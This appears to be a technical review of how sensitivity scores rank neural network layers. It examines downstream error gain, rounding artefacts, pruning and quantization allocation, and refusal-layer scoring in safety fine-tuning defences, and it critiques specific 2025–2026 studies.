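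A separate test with 6-bit rounding split the error at each layer into a part inherited from earlier layers and a part added by the layer itself. In the plain MLPs, each layer multiplied the inherited part by 1.01 to 1.05. A gain of 1.01 per layer increases the inherited error by 22 per cent over 20 layers, which could easily go unnoticed within a score range of 2 to 3. A gain of 1.05 would increase it by a factor of 2.7, and the squared score by a factor of about 7, so it fits the flat profile less well.

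Tarawneh then trained the same kind of network with noise present throughout training. The gain on the inherited error fell to between 0.96 and 0.98 per layer, so each layer slightly reduced the error instead of amplifying it. The squared scores fell in every layer, to 25–32 per cent of their previous value in the hidden layers of the first two thirds of the network and to 38–53 per cent in the last third. Training had therefore shifted the profile towards the late layers without any change to the architecture.

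### Noise injected into LLaMA-2-7B

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, followed single errors through a language model with 32 blocks. They added Gaussian noise to the residual stream after one block, left everything else alone, and recorded the relative error after every later block:

$$R_k = \frac{\|\tilde h_k - h_k\|}{\|h_k\|}.$$

They summarise each injection layer $l$ by the drift ratio

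$$r_l = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{R_L}{R_l}\right],$$

which is the relative error after the last block divided by the relative error at the injection, averaged over inputs. It is a downstream gain that stops at the last block. Noise that begins at 1 per cent of the stream and ends at 2 per cent has a drift ratio of 2.

Jing and colleagues used noise of relative size 0.01 to match the errors that pruning causes. Errors from early layers grew, while those from middle and late layers shrank steadily. Drift ratios did not vary smoothly with depth, and layers a few positions apart in the middle of the network could have quite different ratios. Other model families had the same overall profile.

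The growth from early layers is strong evidence of amplification, because $R_k$ rises only if the error grows faster than the stream. The shrinking can happen even if the error itself doesn't shrink, since an unchanged error becomes a smaller fraction of a growing stream.

Jing and colleagues argue that the network actively corrects these errors by turning the disturbed vector back toward the undisturbed one, because the cosine distance between the two also falls. But for a small error at right angles to the stream, as random noise nearly is, the cosine distance is about $R_k^2/2$, so it falls whenever the relative error falls. Both measurements can therefore fall either because the network corrects the error or because the stream grows. Measuring the absolute length of the error, $\|\tilde h_k - h_k\|$, would distinguish these explanations.

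Vector length also matters because Jing and colleagues set the noise as a fraction of the combined length of all the token vectors in a batch. One extremely long vector therefore raises the noise on every other token. If that vector's length changes later in the network, the drift ratio changes even if the errors on ordinary tokens stay the same.

The total error can grow with depth even when later layers shrink each individual error. Suppose every layer adds an independent error of length 1 and shrinks the error it inherits to 90 per cent of its length. The total error then rises from 1 after the first layer towards a limit of about 2.3. Measurements of a fully compressed model, where every layer adds new error, therefore don't show what happens to an error from one particular layer.

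### Using the drift ratio for pruning

If late layers can absorb the errors that pruning causes, an engineer should be able to remove more weights there. Jing and colleagues tested this with two existing methods for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer: OWL, which detects unusually large activations, and AlphaPruning, which analyses the weight matrices. They took the logarithm of each drift ratio, limited it to between $-\ln 3$ and $\ln 3$, and subtracted the average over layers. They then used the result to shift pruning away from layers with high ratios, keeping the total number of removed weights the same.

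They removed 70 per cent of the weights from seven models, using two pruning procedures, Wanda and SparseGPT. The correction lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by about 7 per cent on average. Perplexity fell in 25 of the 28 combinations, and all three failures were in LLaMA-2-13B. In LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda and OWL, it fell from 30.6 to 23.2, compared with 5.1 for the intact model. On a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks, accuracy rose in 22 of the 28 combinations, but in LLaMA-2-13B with Wanda and OWL it dropped from 47.4 to 39.2 per cent.

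Jing and colleagues tuned the strength of each correction by trying four values on WikiText-2, which they also used to report perplexity, so some of the gain may come from this tuning. To check, they replaced the drift ratios with random numbers and tuned the strength in the same way. In LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda and OWL, the random correction gave an average perplexity of 36.7, worse than no correction, so the drift ratios evidently contain information that helps pruning.

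It is less clear how much of that information is the layer's position. An older method called ATP raises the share of removed weights in equal steps from the first layer to the last, without any such measurement. With Wanda, it brought LLaMA-2-7B down to 22.0, better than either corrected method. The better of the two corrected methods beat ATP in ten of the 14 pairings of model and pruning procedure, but by less than 1 per cent in six of those ten. Most of the benefit may therefore come from pruning early layers less.

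### When rounding is as large as the noise

When Jing and colleagues injected noise with a relative size of 0.0001 at layers 1, 12 and 24 of LLaMA-2-7B, the relative error grew in every case, including at layers where errors of 0.01 had shrunk. They conclude that the network absorbs only large errors. In their explanation, each layer acts on small errors through its Jacobian and the errors accumulate, while larger errors bring in the nonlinear parts of the network, which push the activations back towards their normal values.

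However, Jing and colleagues used FP16 arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. Noise of relative size 0.0001 changes an entry of 0.7 by roughly 0.00007, less than half the gap, so rounding usually restores the original value. The noise still changes smaller entries, where the gaps are narrower. The noise that enters the network therefore differs from what the experimenter intended.

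Rounding also adds errors in later layers. Two runs that differ slightly will round some intermediate results differently, and each layer creates new differences of this kind. The measured error can therefore grow with depth even if every layer shrinks the error it receives.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the network halves any injected error, and rounding adds an independent relative error of 0.0003 by the last block. Injected noise of 0.01 ends up at about 0.005, a drift ratio of 0.50. Noise of 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.58, and noise of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 3, even though the network halves the injected error in every case.

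Jing and colleagues rule out a numerical artefact because the change from growth to absorption is gradual. But the change in this example is also gradual, because the rounding error stays constant while the injected noise shrinks. Repeating the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely, would show whether rounding causes the change. This doubt doesn't apply to the growth of early errors at 0.01, because noise of that size is well above the rounding error.

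Results from other models give some reason to doubt the reversal. Seven of the nine language models that Tarawneh tested responded in proportion to the noise between 0.2 and 1 per cent, which rules out a change from growth to absorption in that range. The other two, the smallest Pythia models, had a larger gain for the smaller noise, as Jing and colleagues would expect. Tarawneh did not test LLaMA-2-7B or noise as low as 0.01 per cent.

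### An early error followed block by block

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, disturbed the vector of a single token before the first block of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 blocks, and tracked the length of the error. Below a certain size, shrinking the disturbance further no longer reduced the measured error, which stayed at about 0.0005. They attribute this floor to FP16 rounding.

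Above the floor, the error grew quickly in the first few blocks, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last blocks. A second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, gave qualitatively the same result. In the level stretch, the error was proportional to the initial disturbance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so the gain did not depend on the size of the error, at least over the fitted range.

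Much of this agrees with the LLaMA-2-7B results at 0.01, after accounting for the difference in units. Jaca and colleagues measured the length of the error, while Jing and colleagues measured its length relative to the stream, so a plateau in the first measurement can appear as absorption in the second. The quick early growth matches the high drift ratios of early layers.

The results disagree at 0.0001. If the stream grows through the middle blocks, an error that stays the same size there shrinks relative to the stream, but Jing and colleagues found that relative error rose at every layer. Rounding could explain the difference, as could differences in the models or in where the error was injected. An error that has already passed through ten blocks no longer points in a random direction, so fresh noise added at block 11 may have a different gain.

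Jaca and colleagues also calculated the Jacobians of the parts of each block. In all but the first few blocks, the feed-forward part (the multilayer perceptron) increased the squared length of a random error on average, by a factor that rose towards the end of the network. The attention part's Jacobian had a norm above one in every block. Errors shrink in the last blocks, although these figures alone would lead a reader to expect the fastest growth there.

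Normalisation partly explains this. Before an error reaches the feed-forward part, normalisation removes the error's component along the stream vector and divides the rest by the typical size of the stream's entries. If that size is 10, a feed-forward part that would otherwise multiply the squared error by 4 outputs a change with 4 per cent of the error's original squared length. Multiplying the Jacobians of the attention and feed-forward parts to argue for error cascading will overstate the growth if the normalisation between them is left out.

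### The direction of the error

All these experiments used random noise, or rounding errors that resemble it. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared random directions with directions that correspond to a concept. They found a direction for gender, for example, by subtracting the average activations for sentences like "She ran home" from the average for sentences like "He ran home". After an early block, usually block 2, they rotated the stream vector towards the chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors near the end of the network.

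Small rotations had almost no effect, and beyond a certain angle the effect rose. Earlier researchers had called the flat part an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define its end as the angle at which the effect reaches half of its maximum (for a pair of directions, half of the smaller maximum). If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the angles for two concept directions on their own, and $\varphi$ sets the proportions of a mixture of them, they describe the angle $\alpha$ for the mixture by

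$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha \cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha \sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, after adjusting for their sensitivities. If $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a larger rotation to leave the plateau, so the network suppresses mixtures more than single concepts. Theories of how networks can compute with more concepts than they have dimensions predict this kind of selective error correction.

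In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for 318 pairs of concept directions (95 per cent interval 2.29 to 2.62) and 2.03 for random directions. The most demanding control, which averaged the differences between unrelated pairs of texts, gave 2.05. The concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned those directions towards random ones, the exponent fell towards 2.

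With $p = 2.3$, close to the median, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a disturbance only about 5 per cent larger than either direction alone for the same effect. Random noise is more like a mixture of many directions. If the same formula held for an even mixture of a thousand, the disturbance would have to be about 1.6 times as large. A sensitivity score based on random noise could therefore understate how strongly the network responds to an error that looks like a real concept, possibly by different amounts at different layers.

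The plateaus seem to contradict the rapid growth of early errors that Jing et al. and Jaca et al. observed. Scale explains part of the conflict. In one Gemma-2-9B example, the halfway threshold was a distance of about 139, so the effect reached at least 278. An early error could grow from length 1 to 5 and still look like no effect on a graph with that range.

The findings still conflict on how the gain changes with error size. On a plateau, the gain is low for small errors and rises for large ones. Jing and colleagues report the reverse for the middle and late layers, where small errors grow and larger ones shrink. The two findings cover different ranges. Noise of relative size 0.01 corresponds to a rotation of about 0.6 degrees, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used rotations of 20 to 30 degrees to change the model's text output. The gain could fall over the first range and rise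 over the second. But if rounding caused the apparent growth at 0.0001, the gain would not actually fall over the first range.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that the plateaus may not be error correction. The network might be returning slightly unusual activations to the region it normally uses, whatever direction they came from. That would still leave the difference between concept directions and random ones unexplained.

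Large errors can behave differently from small ones in simpler networks too. When Tarawneh trained plain MLPs with noise, $G^2$ fell to between 30 and 40 per cent of its previous value at every depth. The shallow networks then tolerated about twice as much noise as before, but the 24-layer networks tolerated no more, even though the drop in $G$ alone implied that all of them should tolerate considerably more. The training had made the deep networks less sensitive to small errors, but large errors still broke them down as easily as before.

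A disturbance can also change the kind of mistake a model makes, which a single score cannot show. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disturbed the layers of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, a model that handles images and text, and gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests designed for stroke patients. They sorted the wrong answers into types, such as words related in meaning or similar in sound. They then used each pattern of mistakes to predict where a patient with the same pattern would have brain damage.

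The prediction matched the actual damage of the most similar patients better than chance in 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions. This result mainly shows that the disturbed model's mistakes resemble those of patients, because Fridriksson and colleagues built the prediction from patient data alone. They also associate different types of mistake with different layers. Disturbing either of two layers could therefore raise the loss by the same amount, even if one disturbance makes the model confuse meanings and the other makes it confuse sounds.

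## When is a high score for an early layer misleading?

An early layer's high sensitivity score reflects a real property of the network, as long as the experimenter controls the size of the disturbance. The score is misleading only when someone uses it to answer a question unrelated to downstream gain. Researchers use layer scores to answer at least three different questions.

People may ask three questions about a network's layers. The first is how much the output will suffer if an error occurs at a given layer, which an engineer needs to know when deciding which layers to store in fewer bits. The second is how much a layer's own computation adds to a particular ability, such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests. The third is which layers hold a given kind of information in a form that later layers or a researcher can read out.

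Downstream gain is relevant when a sensitivity score is used to measure the damage an error causes, because later layers act on the error before it reaches the output. It distorts the score when the goal is to measure how much a layer contributes to a task or to locate where a computation happens. For example, if a network does arithmetic in blocks 18 to 22, noise added after block 3 corrupts the inputs to those blocks. If the noise also grows on the way, accuracy may fall further than with noise added after block 20. A sensitivity ranking would then put block 3 above block 20 for arithmetic, although block 3 does none of it. This is one reason sensitivity scores can disagree with activation patching, which replaces a layer's activations with those from another run.

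### Damage: where to spend extra bits

Harma and colleagues quantized one layer at a time to measure the resulting damage, and they used the scores to decide how many bits each layer gets. Early layers scored higher in three of the four models.

The score is the squared distance between the model's final activations with and without the quantized layer, divided by the largest such distance in the model, so it lies between 0 and 1. In every linear layer, the 32 columns most sensitive to rounding get 8 bits. Of the other columns, the number that get 6 bits is

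$$N_l = R\, S_l\, (d_l - 32),$$

where $S_l$ is the layer's score, $d_l$ is its number of columns, and $R$ is a constant that keeps the average number of bits within the budget. All remaining columns get 4 bits. A layer with a score of 0.8 therefore has four times the share of 6-bit columns of a layer with a score of 0.2.

Removing the gain from these scores would put the bits in the wrong layer. Suppose rounding creates an error of length 1 in an early layer and 1.2 in a late one, and the early error doubles on its way to the output while the late one arrives unchanged. If the errors are independent, the squared error at the output is 4 + 1.44 = 5.44. Two extra bits make a layer's rounding steps a quarter as large, which cuts its squared error to a sixteenth. Giving them to the early layer lowers the total to 1.69, while giving them to the late layer lowers it only to 4.09. The early layer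 has the higher uncorrected score, 4 compared with 1.44. Dividing out the gain changes the scores to 1 and 1.44, so an engineer using them would choose the late layer and end up with more than twice the squared error. Jing and colleagues' drift ratio, which shifts pruning away from layers whose errors grow, relies on the gain in the same way.

However, the benchmark results of Harma and colleagues are only a weak test of the layer scores. Each block of LLaMA-2-7B has seven linear layers, six with 4,096 columns and one with 11,008. Giving 8 bits to 32 columns in each layer raises the average to about 4.025 bits. The main comparisons allow an average of 4.02 to 4.03, so at most about one column in 400 can have 6 bits. Good perplexity at that average is mostly evidence that the 8-bit columns were chosen well. At 4.5 bits, nearly a quarter of the columns would have 6 bits, and the layer scores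 would matter much more.

A score can also be a poor measure of damage if it was computed on a model that differs from the one the engineer will use. Harma and colleagues keep every other layer at full precision while they test one, but in the finished model all the layers contain rounding errors. In the ScaleBITS experiments, estimates made around the original model failed to rank the layers of a heavily compressed one correctly.

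### Early layers with real leverage

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *AG-REPA* that early layers do have more influence over the output. They studied a network that generates speech and other sounds. It turns random noise into a finished recording in small steps, and at each step it predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next move. Engineers can speed up training by pushing the vectors at one of the network's layers towards those of a pretrained audio model, called the teacher. Zhang, Xie and colleagues wanted to know which layers to choose.

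One study located the layers most similar to the teacher by passing the vectors from every layer through the same fixed projection and calculating their cosine similarity with the teacher's vectors. It separately measured each layer's effect by removing that layer's contribution and recording how much the predicted velocity changed. The two rankings were almost opposite. Layers 20 to 24 were consistently the most similar to the teacher, but removing any of layers 16 to 24 had little effect. Removing layers 1 to 3 had a large effect at every step of generation, and layers 6 to 12 mattered only in the middle phase.

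Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that the vectors at layer 20 include everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream, so high similarity there does not mean that layer 20 computed the information. Low similarity is also hard to interpret. They trained the projection on the network's input vectors, so a layer could hold the same information in a form that the projection misses. Even so, a researcher who used the removal scores to find where the network stores the meaning of speech would look in layers 1 to 3, while the layers that most resemble the teacher are at the opposite end of the network.

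Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the influence of early layers to the product of the later layers' Jacobians, and call this a "Butterfly Effect". But they note that the product may also preserve or weaken a change. They therefore use the argument to motivate measuring each layer's effect, and say it does not prove that early layers are always more sensitive.

Their removal score does not separate the size of a layer's contribution from how much later layers amplify it. Layers 1 to 3 could have a large effect because their contributions are large, because later layers respond strongly to them, or both. This hardly matters for choosing where to intervene in training, because a layer with a large influence on the output is a good target whatever the cause. Aligning the layers with the greatest effect reduced the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real audio,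 by 18 per cent for speech and 16 per cent for general audio, relative to the best single fixed layer. But their method can align several layers and weight them differently, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from choosing the right layers.

### Counting refusals to find safety layers

Chat models learn during training to refuse dangerous requests, and several research groups have tried to find the layers responsible. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect training examples that would weaken a model's refusals, so they had to find which layers' vectors to examine, which is a question about location. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wanted to repair models that a user had trained on harmful examples, so they had to find which layers to retrain. That is closer to a question about contribution. Both groups used nearly the same sensitivity score.

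They multiplied the attention and multilayer perceptron weights of one layer by 1.1 or 1.2, then by 0.9 or 0.8, and left the other layers alone. Each time, they counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as requests about how to "kill time". Wu and colleagues used 110 of these. Writing $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$ for the number of refusals with the layer strengthened and weakened, their score is

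$$\psi_l = \max_{\gamma \in \{0.1,\, 0.2\}} \frac{|c_l^+(\gamma) - c_l^-(\gamma)|}{\gamma}.$$

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues leave out the absolute value, so a positive score means that strengthening the layer produces more refusals. But if a layer reduces refusals at both strengths, with values of −300 and −185, the score is the maximum, −185, which is the weaker effect.

Neither formula corrects for depth. The only divisor is the scaling strength $\gamma$, which is the same for every layer. Subtracting one count from the other cancels some of the effect of general damage on the score. If strengthening and weakening a layer both garble the model's answers and reduce refusals equally, the difference is zero. But an effect that reverses when the scaling reverses remains in the score, and later layers can amplify or absorb it.

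The size of the disturbance also varies between layers. In these models the multilayer perceptron multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices together and passes the result through a third, so scaling all three matrices by 1.2 makes the perceptron's output about 1.2³, or 1.73, times as large. This changes the residual stream more in layers where that output is large compared with the stream.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found the strongest scores in layers 13 (+200), 12 (−185), 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135). If depth amplification dominated the scores, the first few layers should have had the strongest ones. Depth also cannot easily explain why layers 12 and 13 have opposite signs, since a disturbance in either passes through almost the same later layers.

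Depth amplification could still change the order of layers within the middle of the network. Layer 8 scores 26 per cent higher than layer 15 in absolute terms, but a disturbance at layer 8 passes through seven more layers. If the refusal count responds in proportion to the disturbance, a gain of a little over 3 per cent per layer would account for the whole difference. If those seven layers shrink the disturbance instead, the score understates layer 8's contribution. Without a measurement of the gain, we can infer little from the ranking about which of the two layers contributes more to refusal.

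Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared their ranking with those from three other methods of protecting models against harmful training:

| Method | What it measures in each layer | Five highest layers |
|---|---|---|
| SLDR | Change in refusals when the weights are scaled | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| Panacea | Size of a weight change optimised to raise the loss on harmful examples | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Size of the gradient at the layer's hidden vectors on harmful examples | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
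| Surgery | A statistic of attention sinks, tokens that attract unusually much attention | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

SLDR's top ten layers include four of Panacea's top ten, four of Targeted Vaccine's and two of Surgery's. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three, so SLDR barely agrees with the other methods beyond chance.

Depth may partly explain why layer 0 scores 0.992 in Targeted Vaccine, about twice the next layer's score. The gradient for a layer contains the Jacobians of all the later layers, so it directly includes the downstream gain. In a pre-norm model, the gradient also tends to be larger where the residual stream has a small norm. Layer 0 could therefore have this lead without doing anything specific to safety. The high ranks of layers 18 and 19 need another explanation.

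An early layer's score can also be misleading because of how the experimenters detect refusals. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry", "can't" or "it is not", so a helpful answer that begins "If you can't go outside" would count. A layer with a high downstream gain could therefore change the count by altering the model's general wording, even if it plays no part in deciding whether to refuse.

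A ranking with these faults can still be good enough for choosing layers, and the way to find out is to compare the chosen layers with others. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did this for two models that they had trained on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples. The figures are the percentage of answers that a separate safety model judged unsafe:

| Layers retrained | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
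| None | 3.2 | 49.4 |
| Highest and lowest score | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Highest score only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score only | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Other layers | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The results do not support their conclusion that retraining both selected layers is essential. In Mistral-7B, retraining the other layers worked almost equally well. In Qwen2.5-7B, retraining the highest-scoring layer alone worked as well as retraining the pair. Differences of 0.1 are also no larger than the standard deviation they found between random seeds in another model. The repair works, but it would probably work with many different choices of layer.

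The same caution applies to DataShield, Wu and colleagues' filter for training data. After training on a general set of instructions, Phi-3-medium gave harmful answers to 62.0 per cent of the requests in one test. Filtering the data with DataShield first reduced this to 17.2 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for the best competing filter. This is good evidence for the filter as a whole, but layers other than the ones it uses might have supplied equally useful vectors.

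### When only the first layers seem to matter

The scoring method can also make a ranking favour early layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In two versions of the test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. In a third, the model had to write its answer.

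In tests that compared probabilities, only removing the first few layers did much harm. In tests where the model wrote its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses of accuracy. The questions and the removed layers were the same in both, so a change in downstream gain cannot explain the difference. A researcher who used only probabilities would have concluded that most of the network contributes little.

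Comparing probabilities is a lenient test because the right answer only has to remain more probable than a few alternatives. When a model writes out its answer, each token depends on the earlier ones, so a single mistake can make everything after it wrong. If removing a layer gave each token a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, only 13 per cent of 200-token answers would avoid one. A layer can therefore be necessary for writing a long answer even if it does none of the reasoning.

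Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Part of this contrast comes from how the tests were scored. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, removing early layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.3, and removing later layers made almost no difference. In a test of looking up stored key-value pairs, the drop reached 0.8, again only for the first few layers. Both tests were scored by comparing probabilities, whereas the main evidence about reasoning comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its solution.

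MathQA, another mathematics test, is a fairer comparison with HellaSwag because it also used probabilities. Removing early layers lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, and the losses continued into the middle of the network. Mathematics does seem to depend on more of the network than common sense does, but the effect is much smaller on MathQA than on GSM8K. The GSM8K results are also not entirely consistent. Song and colleagues report that LLaMA-3.1-8B depends most on its middle and deep layers in one experiment, but on its shallow and middle layers in another, which used prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

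Depth amplification played no part in one of their results. On GSM8K, removing any one of certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up a block's attention part) from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by about 0.6. Layer 35 is the last layer, so no later block could have enlarged the disturbance. The effect must come from what those heads add to the output, or from mistakes that build up as the model writes.

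## How does dividing by a baseline remove the depth effect?

A disturbance at layer $l$ passes through the same later layers whatever text the model is processing. If those layers enlarge it fourfold on every text, the layer's score is four times as high on every text, and dividing its score on one text by its score on another cancels the factor of four. To compute a baseline-normalised score, the experimenter therefore measures the layer's sensitivity under the condition of interest and under a control condition, then divides the first by the second.

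Hu and colleagues' version, Contrastive Sensitivity Normalization, compares badly predicted tokens with well predicted ones. They wanted to find the layers of a mixture-of-experts model that supply rarely mentioned facts, so they could use more computation there. This required measuring what each layer contributes, which downstream gain would distort.

### Scoring hard and easy tokens

Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 tokens from the validation set of C4, a large collection of web text, and recorded the undisturbed model's loss on each. They classed the 10 per cent with the highest loss as hard and the 10 per cent with the lowest loss as easy, and ignored the other 800. They used general web text because benchmark questions could have leaked information about the later tests into the layer scores.

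They take hard tokens to represent rare knowledge and easy tokens to represent common syntax. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", for example, predicting the start of "Ouagadougou" requires a fact, while predicting "of" after "The capital" requires only ordinary usage. But the loss does not show why a token is hard, and some tokens are hard because nothing in the text makes them predictable.

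The next step is to multiply one layer's output by 1.1 and leave the other layers alone:

$$\tilde O_l^{(t)} = (1 + \delta)\, O_l^{(t)}, \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

Here $O_l^{(t)}$ is the output of layer $l$ for token $t$. The score is the usual average rise in loss, taken over a group of tokens $D$:

$$S_l(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{t \in D} \left[\tilde\ell_l^{(t)} - \ell^{(t)}\right],$$

where the tilde marks the loss with layer $l$ disturbed. Each layer gets one score for the 100 hard tokens and one for the 100 easy tokens. Hu and colleagues divide the first by the second and call the result the Relative Knowledge Intensity:

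$$R_l = \frac{S_l(D_{\text{hard}})}{S_l(D_{\text{easy}}) + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ = 0.000001 prevents division by zero and makes no practical difference when the easy score is around 0.01. A ratio of 5 means that the same disturbance raises the loss on hard tokens five times as much as on easy ones.

The division can also remove effects other than the downstream gain. For small disturbances, both scores are proportional to $\delta$, so the choice of $\delta$ cancels. Scaling a layer's output by 1.1 causes an unusually large disturbance if the output is unusually long compared with the residual stream, but this effect also cancels if the output is equally long for both groups.

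It is unclear exactly what Hu and colleagues multiply by 1.1. They call $O_l$ the layer's output, but their formula for that output includes the residual stream. If they scale only the block's own contribution, the test suits their purpose.

If they scaled the whole stream, the score for layer $l$ would reflect the layers after it rather than layer $l$ itself. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) specifies a pre-norm design for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their models, so the next block would add its usual output to a stream that is 10 per cent longer. For the final prediction, this is equivalent to dividing the contributions of all later blocks by 1.1. The last layer would score zero because no blocks follow it.

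The sign of the change in loss also matters. For a small $\delta$, the change on one token is approximately

$$\delta\, \langle \nabla_{O_l} \ell,\; O_l \rangle,$$

the inner product of the layer's output with the gradient of the loss at that output, multiplied by $\delta$. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same inner product to score attention heads, but takes its absolute value before averaging. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) describes this step as crucial, because large positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. Hu and colleagues average the signed changes. If the disturbance raises the loss by 0.30 on one token and lowers it by 0.28 on another, their average is 0.01, while the average absolute change is 0.29.

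### A ranking that reverses

Hu and colleagues do not report $S_l$ or $R_l$ for individual layers, so the scores in this example are invented. They belong to two layers of a 32-layer model:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard tokens | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| Score on easy tokens | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Hard score divided by easy score | 2 | 5 |

The raw scores on hard tokens put layer 2 first. The ratios put layer 30 first.

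A gain of 1.05 per layer could produce these scores. It would enlarge a disturbance 4.3 times from layer 2 and 1.1 times from layer 30. Suppose that without this growth, disturbing either layer would raise the loss on easy tokens by 0.01, and the loss on hard tokens would rise by 0.02 for layer 2 and 0.05 for layer 30. Multiplying the layer 2 numbers by 4.3 and the layer 30 numbers by 1.1 gives the scores in the table. Dividing each layer's hard score by its easy score cancels these factors, leaving 0.02/0.01 = 2 for layer 2 and 0.05/0.01 = 5 for layer 30.

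The same scores could also arise without growth if easy tokens relied on layer 2 about four times as much as on layer 30. The raw ranking would then be correct and the ratios would be misleading. The correction therefore assumes that easy tokens rely on every layer equally, and the four scores are not enough to confirm this.

### Turning ratios into experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a probability for the current token, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities. It weights their outputs by those probabilities and adds the result to the residual stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and normally runs 8 experts per layer, or 384 per token.

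Hu and colleagues keep the total roughly constant but divide it among the layers in proportion to their ratios:

$$k_l = \mathrm{Round}\left(K_{\text{total}} \cdot \frac{R_l}{\sum_j R_j}\right).$$

Here $k_l$ is the number of experts that layer $l$ runs, and $K_{\text{total}}$ is the usual total for the whole model. In the example, layers 2 and 30 would normally run 8 experts each, so 16 are split between them. Layer 2 gets $16 \times 2/7 = 4.6$, which rounds to 5, and layer 30 gets $16 \times 5/7 = 11.4$, which rounds to 11. If the raw scores on hard tokens set the shares instead, layer 2 would get 10 experts and layer 30 would get 6.

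The ratios are calculated once, in advance, so these numbers are the same for every token the model later processes, hard or easy. A separate score helps decide which experts fill the places. It measures how much the loss on hard tokens rises when an expert is removed from the layer. Hu and colleagues add a rescaled version of this score to the router's probability.

Under this rule, the size of a ratio matters as well as its rank. A layer with an average ratio keeps its 8 experts, and one with twice the average gets 16. Suppose 47 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B had a ratio of 2 and one had a ratio of 100, which a single easy score close to zero could produce. The rule would assign 198 experts to that one layer, 70 more than it contains, and leave 4 for each of the others. Hu and colleagues do not describe an upper limit that would prevent this.

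### The derivation line by line

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the ratio in an appendix. It starts from the usual residual form, $h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1})$, and applies the chain rule to the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\nabla_{h_l} \mathcal{L} = \big(J_L \cdots J_{l+1}\big)^{\top} \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}, \qquad J_k = I + \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}.$$

The formula follows from calculus and is exact wherever the layers have derivatives. A mixture-of-experts layer does not have them everywhere, because its output can jump when the router swaps one expert for another. The formula therefore covers only disturbances small enough to leave the later choices of experts unchanged, and scaling an output by 1.1 may change them.

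The next line is an upper bound:

$$\|\nabla_{h_l} \mathcal{L}\| \le \left(\prod_{k=l+1}^{L} (1 + \lambda_k)\right) \|\nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}\|.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F_k$, the smallest upper bound on the factor by which the block can enlarge the difference between any two inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no such bound if its inputs can be of any size. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), attention does have a bound within a limited region of inputs, and this bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

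Normalisation limits the size of the vectors that reach attention, so attention need not be an obstacle in a pre-norm model. The router's jumps are a more serious obstacle. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close together while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart, which is impossible with a finite $\lambda_k$.

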